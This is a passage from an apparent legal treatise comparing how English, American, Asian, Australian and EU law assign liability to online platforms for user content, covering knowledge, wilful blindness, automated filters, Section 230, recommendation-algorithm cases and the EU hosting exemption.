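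The trial judge gave LiveJournal the protection of the safe harbour, but a federal appeals court reversed. It held that the ordinary law of agency determined whether the volunteers had acted for the company. If they had, a court might conclude that LiveJournal itself had put up the posts, and what the volunteers had noticed could count as the company's knowledge. The appeals court left those questions for the trial court. Under this approach, a company that selects its reviewers and directs their work can't disclaim their knowledge just by calling them volunteers. CompuServe, by contrast, had avoided being held responsible for its contractor.

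Another federal appeals court decided *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* in January 2025. Record companies had sued the video site Vimeo over users' clips set to well-known songs. Vimeo's employees had watched many of the clips and "liked" or promoted some of them, but the court still held that Vimeo lacked red flag knowledge. An employee may recognise a hit song without knowing whether the user has a licence or whether the clip is fair use. The record companies had to show that the infringement would have been obvious to an ordinary person with no expertise in music or copyright.

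Under *Vimeo*, then, an operator can know exactly what an item contains without knowing that it infringes. An English operator in Demon's position loses its defence with much less knowledge. The American rule is more sensible where lawful and unlawful copies look identical, but it means that the fact that an employee watched a clip is of little use to copyright owners. Sending a notice helps them much more, though it takes time for every clip.

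### Deliberate avoidance

Someone who suspects the truth and takes care not to confirm it is wilfully blind, and courts commonly treat that as actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required the defendant to believe that there was a high probability that a fact existed and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a French company's deep fryer, which it bought in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for relevant patents but didn't tell him about the copying.

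In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a host could also lose its safe harbour for wilful blindness if it had avoided learning about particular infringements. A general awareness that users were uploading pirated clips was not enough.

These requirements make wilful blindness narrower than constructive knowledge. The staff at *Mudie's* had been careless, but no one showed that they suspected anything. An operator that weakens a filter because of the ads it was catching has acted deliberately. A court is unlikely to find wilful blindness where an operator simply never bought a filter, unless the operator had a particular item in mind. The unopened complaints inbox falls between these cases, and it looks worse if the owner stopped opening it after the first few letters.

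### When only software has looked

An operator's software may have examined an item that no employee has seen. A matching program compares a new file with files that someone has already identified, such as copyrighted songs. A classifier scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as harassment. *Godfrey*, *Murray*, *Mavrix* and *Vimeo* do not settle whether a match or a score counts as the operator's knowledge, because those courts considered what people had read or heard.

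The case for counting a match as knowledge is fairly strong. If a record company's software finds a song and emails the operator, the email can give the operator knowledge even though no person wrote it. It would be strange if the same result from the operator's own software could not. But a match only shows that two files are the same or nearly the same. It can't show that the user lacked a licence, and after *Vimeo* even an employee who recognised the song might not know that.

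A classifier's score is weaker evidence, especially when unlawful items are rare. Suppose one post in a thousand is unlawful, and a classifier catches 95% of the unlawful posts but also flags 2% of the lawful ones. Out of a million posts, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 19,980. Fewer than one flagged post in twenty would be unlawful, so it would be unfair to say the operator knew that each one was. A flag gives the operator a reason to check the post, so it is more like the public notices in *Mudie's* than actual knowledge. An operator in New Zealand that ignored a flag might still avoid liability, because having reason to know is not enough there.

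The clearest ruling on a machine's state of mind comes from a cryptocurrency dispute. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with software that needed almost no human help. The software normally based its prices on other traders' orders. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed it, worried that it would stall if there were too few orders. He programmed it to use an artificial price in that situation, 10 bitcoins for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The going rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoins.

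That month Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its programs, which stopped supplying orders to the exchange. As orders ran out, the exchange's software wrongly classed two customers as unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

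In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. But a program had made the trades for B2C2, and nobody there had known they were taking place. The Singapore Court of Appeal held by a majority that judges should look at what the programmer knew if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The relevant period runs from when the program is written until the contract is made, so a person who discovers a mistake after the program is written but lets it keep running cannot plead ignorance.

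The majority did not require Boonen to have foreseen these particular trades. It considered whether he had known, or should have known, that anyone who accepted his price would "only ever" do so by mistake, and whether he had set out to exploit that. It found that neither was the case. He had thought such trades unlikely and had chosen the price mainly to protect his own system. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how reliable the exchange was, not about the terms of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

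Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the Singapore court, dissented. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and thought it artificial to judge the trades by what Boonen had believed when he wrote the program months earlier. He would have considered what any reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. That was easy to answer, because Boonen himself saw them the next morning and sent an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

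*Quoine* is a contract case, but both approaches could apply to publishing. Under the majority's approach, a court would examine what the designers of a website's software expected it to let through. Their knowledge of a type of unlawful item would be enough, which helps a claimant who cannot show that anyone knew of a particular post. But the words "only ever" set a very high standard. The designers of an ordinary forum know that some posts will be libellous but that most will not. A claimant could succeed more easily against a firm that had designed a filter to let through coded advertisements for a crime.

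Under Mance's approach, an operator would be treated as knowing whatever a reasonable person would have realised on seeing the item. That would cover an obviously unlawful post, but it would make an operator's ignorance of such posts irrelevant, however many millions it carried. Mance was deciding whether to reverse a windfall, and he thought reversing it would harm nobody. Making a company pay damages for something it had never seen is a bigger step than that.

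The majority relied heavily on B2C2's program having done just what Boonen had told it to do. A modern classifier may also give the same post the same score every time, but it derived its scoring rule from examples, and nobody wrote that rule. The developers know which examples they used, how often the classifier was wrong in tests and what score they chose as the cutoff, but they usually can't say in advance what it will do with a given post. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own", and the higher court did not need to go further to decide the appeal.

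### Knowledge together with control

In *Oriental Press v Fevaworks* (2013), Hong Kong's highest court used an operator's knowledge to decide what kind of publisher it is. Fevaworks ran the Golden Forum, a discussion site that received thousands of messages an hour at busy times. Users had posted accusations against a newspaper group and people connected with it. Fevaworks removed some within hours of a complaint and others as soon as its own staff noticed them.

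The judges in *Voller* praised the Hong Kong decision in *Fevaworks* for treating a forum's hosts as publishers from the start. The Hong Kong court rejected the comparison with a noticeboard or a wall, whose owner usually hasn't invited anyone to write on it. But it did not think that every publisher should be strictly liable like a newspaper. An operator is strictly liable only if, before publication, it knows the content or can easily find it out, and can realistically stop it from appearing. The operator need not realise that the content is defamatory in law. An editor ordinarily meets both conditions, but Fevaworks met neither, so it could plead innocent dissemination. The defence succeeded because Fevaworks had acted promptly once it knew of the content.

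Requiring both conditions avoids wrongly treating some companies as editors. A telephone company does not become an editor because it happens to learn what a caller plans to say, and neither does a host that can delete material only after the damage is done. The clerk in the imaginary ads office, who reads each ad before accepting it, plainly meets both conditions. *Thompson* is harder to fit, because the Canberra television station could not easily have found out what a live interview would contain.

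The phrase about finding out easily may now cause trouble for operators. In 2013 it was unrealistic to read thousands of messages an hour before posting them. A language model can now check them all and hold back those that accuse somebody of a crime. If having such a tool means that the operator can easily find out what a message contains, a forum that screens every message could meet both conditions and become strictly liable for anything it lets through. A court could avoid this result by requiring that a person be able to know the content easily, or by treating a program's reading as different from an editor's, but the Hong Kong judges did not have to choose.

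### A defence that depends on procedure

Australian legislators have taken a different approach by creating a defence for "digital intermediaries". New South Wales introduced it in July 2024, and Victoria followed that September. It covers people who provide or administer an online service but did not write or post the item, so it can protect a newspaper with a Facebook page as well as Facebook. The defendant must show that it gave people an accessible way to complain. If the claimant complained in writing, the defendant must also show that someone took reasonable steps, within seven days of the complaint, to prevent access to the item.

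Neither condition refers to what the operator knew, so it doesn't matter whether a classifier had flagged the comment a month earlier. The media companies in *Voller* had to worry about how many hostile comments they should have expected, but under the new defence they would mainly need a working complaints form and someone to answer it. An operator that sets up its service out of malice loses the defence. A separate exemption for ordinary automated search results would probably defeat a claim like Duffy's.

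The legislation avoids most of the difficulties about knowledge, with some loss of accuracy. A complaint does not have to prove that the item is false. An operator that removes the item within a week is safe, while one that believes the author and leaves it up needs another defence. Someone can therefore use a complaint to suppress a true accusation. A person who doesn't know that the item exists cannot complain about it, even if the operator knows about it.

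### When knowing is not enough

In copyright, the US Supreme Court has since decided that even well-documented knowledge does not make an internet provider liable for its customers' infringements. Cox Communications had about six million internet subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detected illegal sharing of songs and traced it to particular internet connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement over roughly two years.

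Cox responded to infringement notices by warning the customer, then suspending service, and after 13 notices it would consider ending the account. In that period it ended only 32 accounts for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement that the notices identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court set the amount aside but agreed that Cox was contributorily liable, because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

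On March 25, 2026, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising the service for that purpose, or tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and "mere knowledge" that customers will infringe does not establish intent.

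Thomas relied on earlier cases, including the 1984 decision that Sony, then a defendant, won over its Betamax video recorder. That precedent is less close than it looks, because Sony had no connection with buyers after selling them a recorder, whereas Cox supplied its service every day and could cut it off. Thomas treated Cox's failure to cut off service as a failure to prevent infringement, which earlier cases had also held was not enough on its own for liability. MarkMonitor's notices concerned specific accounts, but that did not change the result. Thomas did not suggest that the notices were worth less because software had produced them.

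Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's view that a provider can be liable in only two ways. Under that rule, she wrote, a provider could without risk sell a connection to a customer who says that another provider cut him off for years of piracy. She also thought the rule made the DMCA's safe harbour for access providers pointless, since Congress had offered protection to companies that cut off repeat infringers and they no longer needed it. Thomas answered that the DMCA created defences, not liability, and that failing to qualify for one does not count against a company.

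Sotomayor would have applied the ordinary law on helping someone commit a wrong, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. She thought Cox knew too little even for that inference. The law firm Procopio explains that the notices identified internet connections, not the people using them. A connection might serve a household, a coffee shop or a dormitory.

According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the *Cox* majority apparently rejected the older test of knowledge plus material contribution. *Netcom* applied that test to an operator that ignored a warning, so this part of *Netcom* is now hard to defend. Vicarious liability, which depends on control and profit, was not before the Court. *Cox* does not change libel law either, although its result resembles *Anderson*, where the telephone company won even though its managers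 had heard the recording.

The ruling reaches well beyond access providers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects it to make it harder to hold online platforms and AI companies liable for what their users do. An AI company can often see which account typed a prompt and what the system produced, far more than Cox could see. That difference could matter a great deal under Sotomayor's approach, but under the majority's rule it would matter only as evidence that the company had encouraged infringement or built its service for it.

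## How US law answered: from Prodigy to Section 230 and recommendation algorithms

In 1995 a New York judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it controlled what users posted, not because of anything it knew. Control here means power over whether, how and in what order content reaches readers. Within a year Congress passed Section 230, which made control mostly irrelevant to liability. Judges now disagree about whether recommendation algorithms have restored some of its importance.

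### Prodigy and its filter

Prodigy ran an online service with at least two million subscribers. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its financial bulletin board, *Money Talk*, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of fraud in a share offering. The user called the offering "100% criminal fraud" and the firm a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". The firm and Porush sued Prodigy for libel.

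Justice Stuart Ain held in May 1995 that Prodigy was a publisher of the messages its users posted. Computer underground Digest (1995), an electronic newsletter, reprinted his opinion in full a week later. Prodigy's guidelines asked users not to post insulting messages and warned that it would remove any in bad taste. A program scanned every message for offensive language before it appeared. Contracted "board leaders" enforced the guidelines and could delete a message and send its author a ready-made explanation. Prodigy had advertised itself as a service for families, and one of its managers had compared it in print to a responsible newspaper.

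Prodigy answered that it had long since stopped reviewing every message by hand, and that nobody could do so when users posted 60,000 a day. Ain noted that Prodigy had produced no documents about the change, and he did not think control had to be complete anyway. Prodigy used "technology and manpower" to delete notes it found offensive. He reasoned that this involved making decisions about content, and that such decisions make a newspaper more than a conduit.

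The judge in the Prodigy case wrote that courts should usually compare bulletin boards to bookshops and libraries, and he agreed with *Cubby*, which had held CompuServe only to a distributor's liability. He also agreed with a decision about local television stations that had relayed a network's report on apple growers. Because of the time difference, the stations had three hours to stop the report, and they had occasionally censored other network programmes. The court still refused to hold that the power to censor created a duty to use it. He considered Prodigy different because it had made a "conscious choice" to exercise its control.

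Prodigy's contract with Charles Epstein, the leader of *Money Talk*, stated that he was not its agent and was solely responsible for his actions. Ain did not treat this wording as decisive because Prodigy required board leaders to enforce its guidelines and managed their work. This part of the decision is hard to reconcile with *Cubby*, since CompuServe's contractor had also agreed to review and delete material under CompuServe's standards.

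A more serious weakness is that Prodigy became liable for the accuracy of messages it had screened only for taste. Its program looked for offensive words. An accusation of fraud need not contain any, and the program could not have judged whether the accusation was true. Unlike a newspaper, which chooses what it prints, Prodigy had only excluded some messages.

The ruling also gave other operators a reason to switch off their filters, much as the owner of the imaginary ads office had a reason to keep a form that accepted everything. Ain considered this objection and thought that customers who wanted a supervised service would pay enough to compensate the operator for the added risk. That might work for a subscription service that is sued occasionally, but it is less convincing if deleting a few insults makes the operator strictly liable for 60,000 messages a day.

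Ain had decided only two preliminary issues, and MediaLawLetter (1995) pointed out that a trial would still have to decide whether the accusations were false. Prodigy apologised and settled later that year, so Ain's opinion remained the view of a single trial judge, which other courts did not have to follow.

### Section 230, clause by clause

Congress was then working on the Communications Decency Act, a law meant mainly to keep indecent material away from children. Ain's ruling threatened companies that were trying to do the same thing voluntarily. Nine months after the ruling, the Act became law, with an amendment that is now Section 230.

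The official text is in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under subsection (c)(1), no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Courts divide this into three requirements:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, which is any system that gives multiple users access to a server. This includes web forums, social networks and internet access providers. Because the clause also covers users, it would protect someone who merely runs a page on Facebook, as the media companies in *Voller* did.
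2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information. Courts apply this to negligence and other claims as well as libel if the duty in question is really a publisher's duty.
3. The information came from somebody else. An "information content provider" is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so an operator that helps to write an item loses the protection for that item.

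Under subsection (c)(2)(A), an operator is not liable for acting voluntarily and in good faith to restrict material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The likely plaintiff is the user whose post was removed, whereas (c)(1) is mainly a defence against people whom a post has injured. Paragraph (B) protects those who provide others with blocking tools, such as filtering software for parents.

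One of the statute's stated purposes is to remove "disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies". Ain's ruling had created such a disincentive. Under (c)(1), Prodigy would have had a defence to Stratton Oakmont's claim whether or not it used a filter.

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so the courts in *LoopNet* and *Cartoon Network* had to decide who made the copies. In 2018, after Backpage had won its case under the earlier text, Congress added an exception for certain sex trafficking claims and declared that it had never intended to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution.

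### Zeran and liability after a complaint

The statute mentions publishers but not distributors. If Congress meant only to undo *Prodigy*, an operator might still be liable once it knew about an item, like the library in *Mudie's*.

Kenneth Zeran made that argument after an anonymous hoax. In April 1995, six days after a deadly bombing at a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an ad on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. The ad told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle, which he could not change because he ran his business on it. He telephoned AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the ad, but similar ones appeared over the next few days. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then an Oklahoma City radio announcer repeated the ad on the air and urged listeners to call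 Zeran.

Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the ads, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen for new ones. In *Zeran v. America Online*, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim (Wilkinson, 1997). It held that distributor liability is "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability", relying on the old rule that everyone who takes part in publication is a publisher, including newsvendors. The court added that a complaint puts an operator in a publisher's position because the operator must then decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the item.

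His practical argument was that every complaint would require an investigation, a legal judgment and a quick decision. Because an operator could be liable for leaving an item up but not for taking it down, it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. People could then suppress speech they disliked by sending a complaint. Operators would also stop screening, because the more they knew about what was posted, the more they could be liable for.

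Critics have attacked this reading ever since. In a separate opinion in a 2024 case about TikTok, Judge Matey argued that Congress was responding to *Cubby* and *Prodigy*, which both used "publisher" and "distributor" for different classes of defendant. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* objects that Wilkinson found a broad aim of promoting free speech in a law designed to encourage the screening of indecent material. That objection goes too far, because the statute also sets out a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Both sides have a point about the meaning of "publisher", since lawyers had used the word in the wide sense for centuries but the judges in the two rulings Congress had in mind used it in the narrow sense.

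The facts of *Zeran* do not illustrate Wilkinson's practical worries very well. AOL had no disputed accusation to investigate, because the complaint came from the man whose telephone number was in the ads, and he could say with authority that he was not selling T-shirts. He also could not easily sue the real wrongdoer, because nobody had identified who posted the ads. A duty to act on simple complaints like his would have been far less burdensome than the general duty Wilkinson described. But the statute contains no procedure for separating simple complaints from difficult ones, and the court did not create one.

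Nearly every federal appeals court that has considered the question has followed *Zeran*, so American law rejects both the knowledge argument and the substitution argument for content that other people supply. Knowing about the content does not make an operator liable, and neither does doing a publisher's work, because the statute bars claims over what Wilkinson called "a publisher's traditional editorial functions".

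Under Section 230, it makes little difference whether a person or a machine does the publishing. Suppose the ads office moved online but kept its clerk, who read the ad about the plumber and approved it without changing a word. Section 230 would probably still protect the office, although an office that printed the ad after the same approval would be answerable as a publisher under libel law. The plumber could sue the online office only if it had helped create the accusation, so its liability depends mainly on who supplied the information.

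### Recommendations as matchmaking

That question was fairly easy to answer when a bulletin board displayed whatever users posted. Social networks now use algorithms to choose which posts each user sees and to suggest people and groups. Users write the posts, but they don't decide which strangers see each one.

In *Force v. Facebook*, American victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives sued Facebook under anti-terrorism laws. They argued that Facebook had gone beyond publishing by using algorithms to bring Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected this argument by a majority. It found that the ordinary meaning of "publisher" does not exclude a company that uses software to match content to readers. The majority reasoned that arranging and distributing content always connects speakers with audiences,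 in older media as well as on the internet.

Katzmann (2019), in *Force v. Facebook, Inc*, dissented on this point. He asked the reader to imagine being a published author whose acquaintance telephones, says he has read all of your work and all of another author's, and gives you that author's contact details. Over time he suggests more people. Katzmann wrote that you might call him a matchmaker, but you would hardly call him the publisher of the other authors' work. He also reasoned that Facebook's algorithm communicates its own message, "that it thinks you, the reader — you, specifically ..." (quoted in Courthouse News, *Facebook Not Liable for Connecting Terrorists Among Users*).

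The comparison works well for friend suggestions, because introducing two people is not the same as publishing what either of them has written. Bloomberg quotes Katzmann's description of Facebook as "proactively creating networks of people". The comparison works less well for a feed of posts, because the company is putting another person's words in front of the reader. A newspaper's front page also conveys that the editors expect readers to be interested. Its message is less personal than a feed's, but the statute does not require a publisher to show everyone the same thing.

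The Supreme Court declined to hear *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* in 2020. Three years later it heard a similar case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, but resolved it without interpreting Section 230.

### Anderson: the feed as TikTok's own speech

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's algorithm put a "Blackout Challenge" video on her For You Page, the stream of videos that the app selects for each user. Such videos encourage viewers to film themselves choking until they pass out. She tried the challenge and died. Her mother alleged that TikTok knew that the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was showing it to children and that several children had already died.

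In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (Shwartz, 2024), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed claims about TikTok's recommendation to proceed. Writing for the majority, Shwartz relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that summer about state laws that limited how platforms could select and present users' posts. The Court had reasoned that a feed reflecting a platform's editorial judgments is the platform's own expressive product, so the First Amendment protects it. Shwartz concluded that if the feed is the platform's speech under the Constitution, it is also the platform's speech under Section 230. Because the statute protects only information "provided by another", she found that it did not bar claims about TikTok's own recommendation.

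She limited the ruling in two ways. Nylah had not searched for the video, and if she had, the court might have regarded TikTok as more like a repository of other people's videos than a promoter of them. *Moody* had also left open the status of algorithms that respond solely to users' online behaviour, and TikTok conceded that its own was not one of these. The decision meant only that Section 230 could not defeat these claims at the outset. To hold TikTok liable for the death, the mother would still have to prove them under state law.

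Part of the ruling's appeal is that platforms otherwise seem to take inconsistent positions, describing their feeds as their own speech when a state regulates them and as somebody else's when an injured person sues. Justice Thomas had made this complaint a few weeks earlier, and Shwartz quoted him.

But the two positions are compatible. When a newspaper prints readers' letters, its selection is its own expression, and each letter is still the reader's statement. Libel law still makes the newspaper liable for the letter, and Section 230 was designed to remove that liability online. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* similarly argues that a constitutional right to arrange other people's posts does not turn any one of them into the platform's own statement. The statute also lists software that can "pick, choose" or "organize" content among the services it covers. Matey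 replied, correctly, that this is only a definition and gives nobody immunity, but it does suggest that Congress did not expect a service to lose its protection simply by choosing content.

The reasoning could also revive the problem that *Prodigy* created. Under *Moody*, removing or demoting posts is as much an editorial judgment as promoting them. If those judgments make the whole feed the operator's own speech, an operator that uses its algorithm to keep dangerous videos away from children may have less protection than one whose algorithm simply follows users' behaviour. The law review article *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* calls this a new "moderator's dilemma". A critic quoted in MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms* went further, concluding that Section 230 would never apply to a service that curates, because no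 third-party content would be left. Goldman (2024) titled his piece *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. These predictions assume that other courts will ignore Shwartz's limits, which is possible but not certain.

A narrower argument could have led to the same result. Writing for EPIC, a digital rights group, McBrien (2024) agrees in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* that claims about TikTok's own design should survive, but disagrees with the court's constitutional reasoning. TikTok, not a user, decided to send this video to a ten-year-old who had not asked for it. A court could hold the company responsible for that decision without treating every video in the feed as its statement.

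Matey reached a similar result by reviving the knowledge argument. He would have dismissed any claim based only on the videos' presence on TikTok, but allowed claims that TikTok kept hosting and recommending them when it knew they were killing children. His approach fits the allegations better than the majority's, because the mother's strongest point was TikTok's knowledge. But it would require courts to abandon *Zeran* and deal with the problems with complaints that Wilkinson described.

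### M.P.: the algorithm as an ordinary editor

In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, ruled on a lawsuit by M.P., whose father, Clementa Pinckney, was one of nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She alleged that Facebook had designed its algorithm to promote divisive material because such material kept users engaged, and that this had helped to radicalise Roof. She argued that the algorithm was a defective product, hoping to avoid a claim about publishing.

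Writing for the majority in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, Keenan (2025) held that Section 230 barred the claim. To show that the algorithm was dangerous, M.P. had to show that it favoured one type of content over another, so her case depended on what the posts said. Keenan compared Facebook to a newspaper editor who puts the stories most likely to sell the paper on the front page, above the fold. A newspaper that does this is still a publisher, and she wrote that using an algorithm for the same purpose "does not change the underlying nature of the act".

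Keenan and Shwartz both compared the algorithm to a human editor but reached opposite results. Keenan reasoned that an editor's selection is the core of publishing, and Section 230 forbids liability for publishing other people's information. Shwartz reasoned that the selection is the editor's own expression, so the information does not come from another person. Their disagreement is a difficulty for the substitution argument, because both judges accepted that a machine was doing an editor's work, and that alone did not settle whether its operator should be liable.

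Keenan's view is closer to the statute, because Congress passed it to protect a company that Ain had compared to a newspaper editor. Under that view, a company can build a system to spread whatever provokes people most and have the same protection as one that shows posts in the order they arrive. Keenan acknowledged the widespread concern but thought that only Congress could change the law. M.P. would have lost anyway, because the majority found that she had not explained how much time Roof spent on Facebook or how his use of it led to the murders.

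Judge Rushing agreed with Keenan about the feed but dissented about Facebook's group suggestions. The words "Groups You Should Join" come from Facebook, not from a user, and Rushing would have treated a recommendation of an extremist group as Facebook's own statement. The majority answered that M.P. had not claimed that Roof saw those words, and it left the question open.

Rushing's distinction has the advantage of a clear basis in the text, since somebody at Facebook wrote the suggestion. It might be easy to avoid, though. A company could drop the words "You Should Join" and simply display the group, with much the same effect on the user. The judges' positions differ on three kinds of activity:

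| Opinion | Merely hosting a post | Choosing posts for a user's feed | Suggesting a person or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Force* majority | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Katzmann | Protected | Not protected where Facebook suggests the content | Not protected |
| Shwartz | Left to the trial court | Not protected if the algorithm reflects the platform's own judgments | Not considered |
| Matey | Protected until the operator knows of the harm | Not protected if the operator knows of the harm | Not considered |
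| Keenan | Protected | Protected | Left open |
| Rushing | Protected | Protected | Not protected |

### Later rulings

In 2025 a divided New York appeals court sided with the platforms in *Patterson v. Meta*. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) reports that the court protected recommendation algorithms both as publishing activity under Section 230 and as editorial decisions under the First Amendment. On Shwartz's reasoning, a platform cannot have both protections, because First Amendment protection makes the feed the platform's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. In March 2026 the law firm Gupta Wessler (2026) filed a brief in an appeal from the same court, arguing that Section 230 is only a defence to traditional publisher liability and that the companies had designed their platforms to be addictive.

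Claims about the design of a service have sometimes succeeded where claims about its content failed. *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X* (Berg, 2025) describes a suit by two victims over videos made of them when they were 13. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Section 230 barred their claim that X had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking. It allowed their claims of negligence and defective design over X's system for reporting such material. A better reporting system would not require X to judge posts in advance, so a court can more plausibly separate the duty to provide one from a publisher's duties.

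In August 2026, the same court made the statute less useful to operators without deciding what it covers. Meta and TikTok had appealed rulings that let lawsuits over harm to young users continue. The court dismissed the appeals because Section 230 is a defence to liability and "not immunity from suit", according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A trial judge can still dismiss a case under the statute. If the judge refuses, the company must ordinarily wait until the case ends to appeal, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains.

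EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the decision, noting that the full Ninth Circuit said in 2008 that websites should not have to fight "costly and protracted legal battles". The objection has some force, because a small operator that cannot afford a trial may settle a weak claim. For larger companies, trials have become a real risk. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports that in March a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media.

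M.P. had already asked the Supreme Court, in her *MP v Meta Petition* (2025), whether recommending groups to Roof fell outside Section 230. In May 2026 the law firm Crowell observed that the justices had so far declined every request to settle such questions, although the conflict between the Third Circuit and other courts might eventually force them to.

### Proposals to repeal or amend the statute

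Section 230 was still in force in early December 2026. Some members of Congress want to end it on a fixed date (a "sunset"). In late November, Fight for the Future was still using its campaign page, *Bad Internet Bills*, to ask Americans to oppose these efforts. Congress has recently been more active on child safety. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots, which conflicted with a package the House had already passed. Those measures would add new duties but would not repeal Section 230.

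If Congress repealed the statute without replacing it, the common law would govern libel claims against operators. Judges would again have to choose between the approaches in *Cubby* and *Prodigy*, though the First Amendment would limit how strict they could be. Operators that use filters would have the most to fear from *Prodigy*, and nearly every large service now uses them.

A more selective amendment, drafted by Sen. Warner's office, would keep the basic rule but remove the protection where an operator has accepted payment to make the speech available, or has created or funded it. The operator would also have to prove that it qualifies for the defence. Payment is easier to prove than knowledge or editorial control, and an operator that charges for an ad has at least one occasion to look at it. But the exception would apply whether or not anyone had looked. The owner of the online ads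 office, who charges for every ad, would lose Section 230's protection for all of them, while a free site carrying the same accusation about the plumber would keep it.

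## How EU law answered: neutrality, knowledge and control by algorithm

AOL was slow to act on Kenneth Zeran's phone call about the false T-shirt ads, but Section 230 protected it anyway. In the European Union, a company in AOL's position would risk losing its protection after such a call. The hosting exemption covers companies that store other people's content, but only until they know that an item is illegal and fail to remove it promptly. *Be careful what you wish for* (Tuchtfeld, 2023) contrasts this arrangement, known as notice and takedown, with the nearly complete immunity of American services. The exemption began in 2000 as Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive. In February 2024, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced it with almost the same wording.

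This largely puts the knowledge argument into law. But since 2010 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has also considered whether an operator is neutral towards the content. In June 2026 it explained neutrality in a way that could deny the exemption to many services whose algorithms choose what people see.

### The conditions of the exemption

Before the 2026 ruling, one of the Court's advisers, known as Advocates General, published his advice. Szpunar (2025), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025*, quotes Article 14 in full. It has four main elements:

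1. The service consists of storing information that a user provided, and the operator stores it at that user's request.
2. The operator has no "actual knowledge" of illegal activity or information. If the claim is for damages, the operator must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent.
3. An operator that gains such knowledge or awareness keeps its protection if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the item or block access to it. The article sets no number of days.
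4. The user is not acting under the operator's authority or control. A newspaper could not claim the exemption for a staff columnist just because she uploads her own articles.

A single EU exemption covers libel, trade marks, hate speech and most other kinds of illegal content, whereas Section 230 leaves out intellectual property. The EU exemption protects operators from damages and punishment, but not from court orders to end or prevent an infringement. Article 15 of the directive, now Article 8 of the DSA, bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store. Without that ban, a state could require operators to check all of it and then treat them as knowing what it contains.

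The awareness rule resembles the constructive knowledge test in *Mudie's* but is narrower. A European host counts as aware only if it actually knew the relevant facts, although a court may then decide what a sensible business would have concluded from them.

Judges read these conditions together with recital 42 in the directive's preamble. It describes the protected activity as "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature", which implies that the company has neither knowledge of the information nor control over it. Automation was therefore a reason to protect the operator, because if software stores every file that arrives, nobody at the company has picked out the illegal one. A firm whose employees did the same work by hand would have had a weaker claim. This reasoning is the opposite of the substitution argument and close to Eady's in *Designtechnica*.

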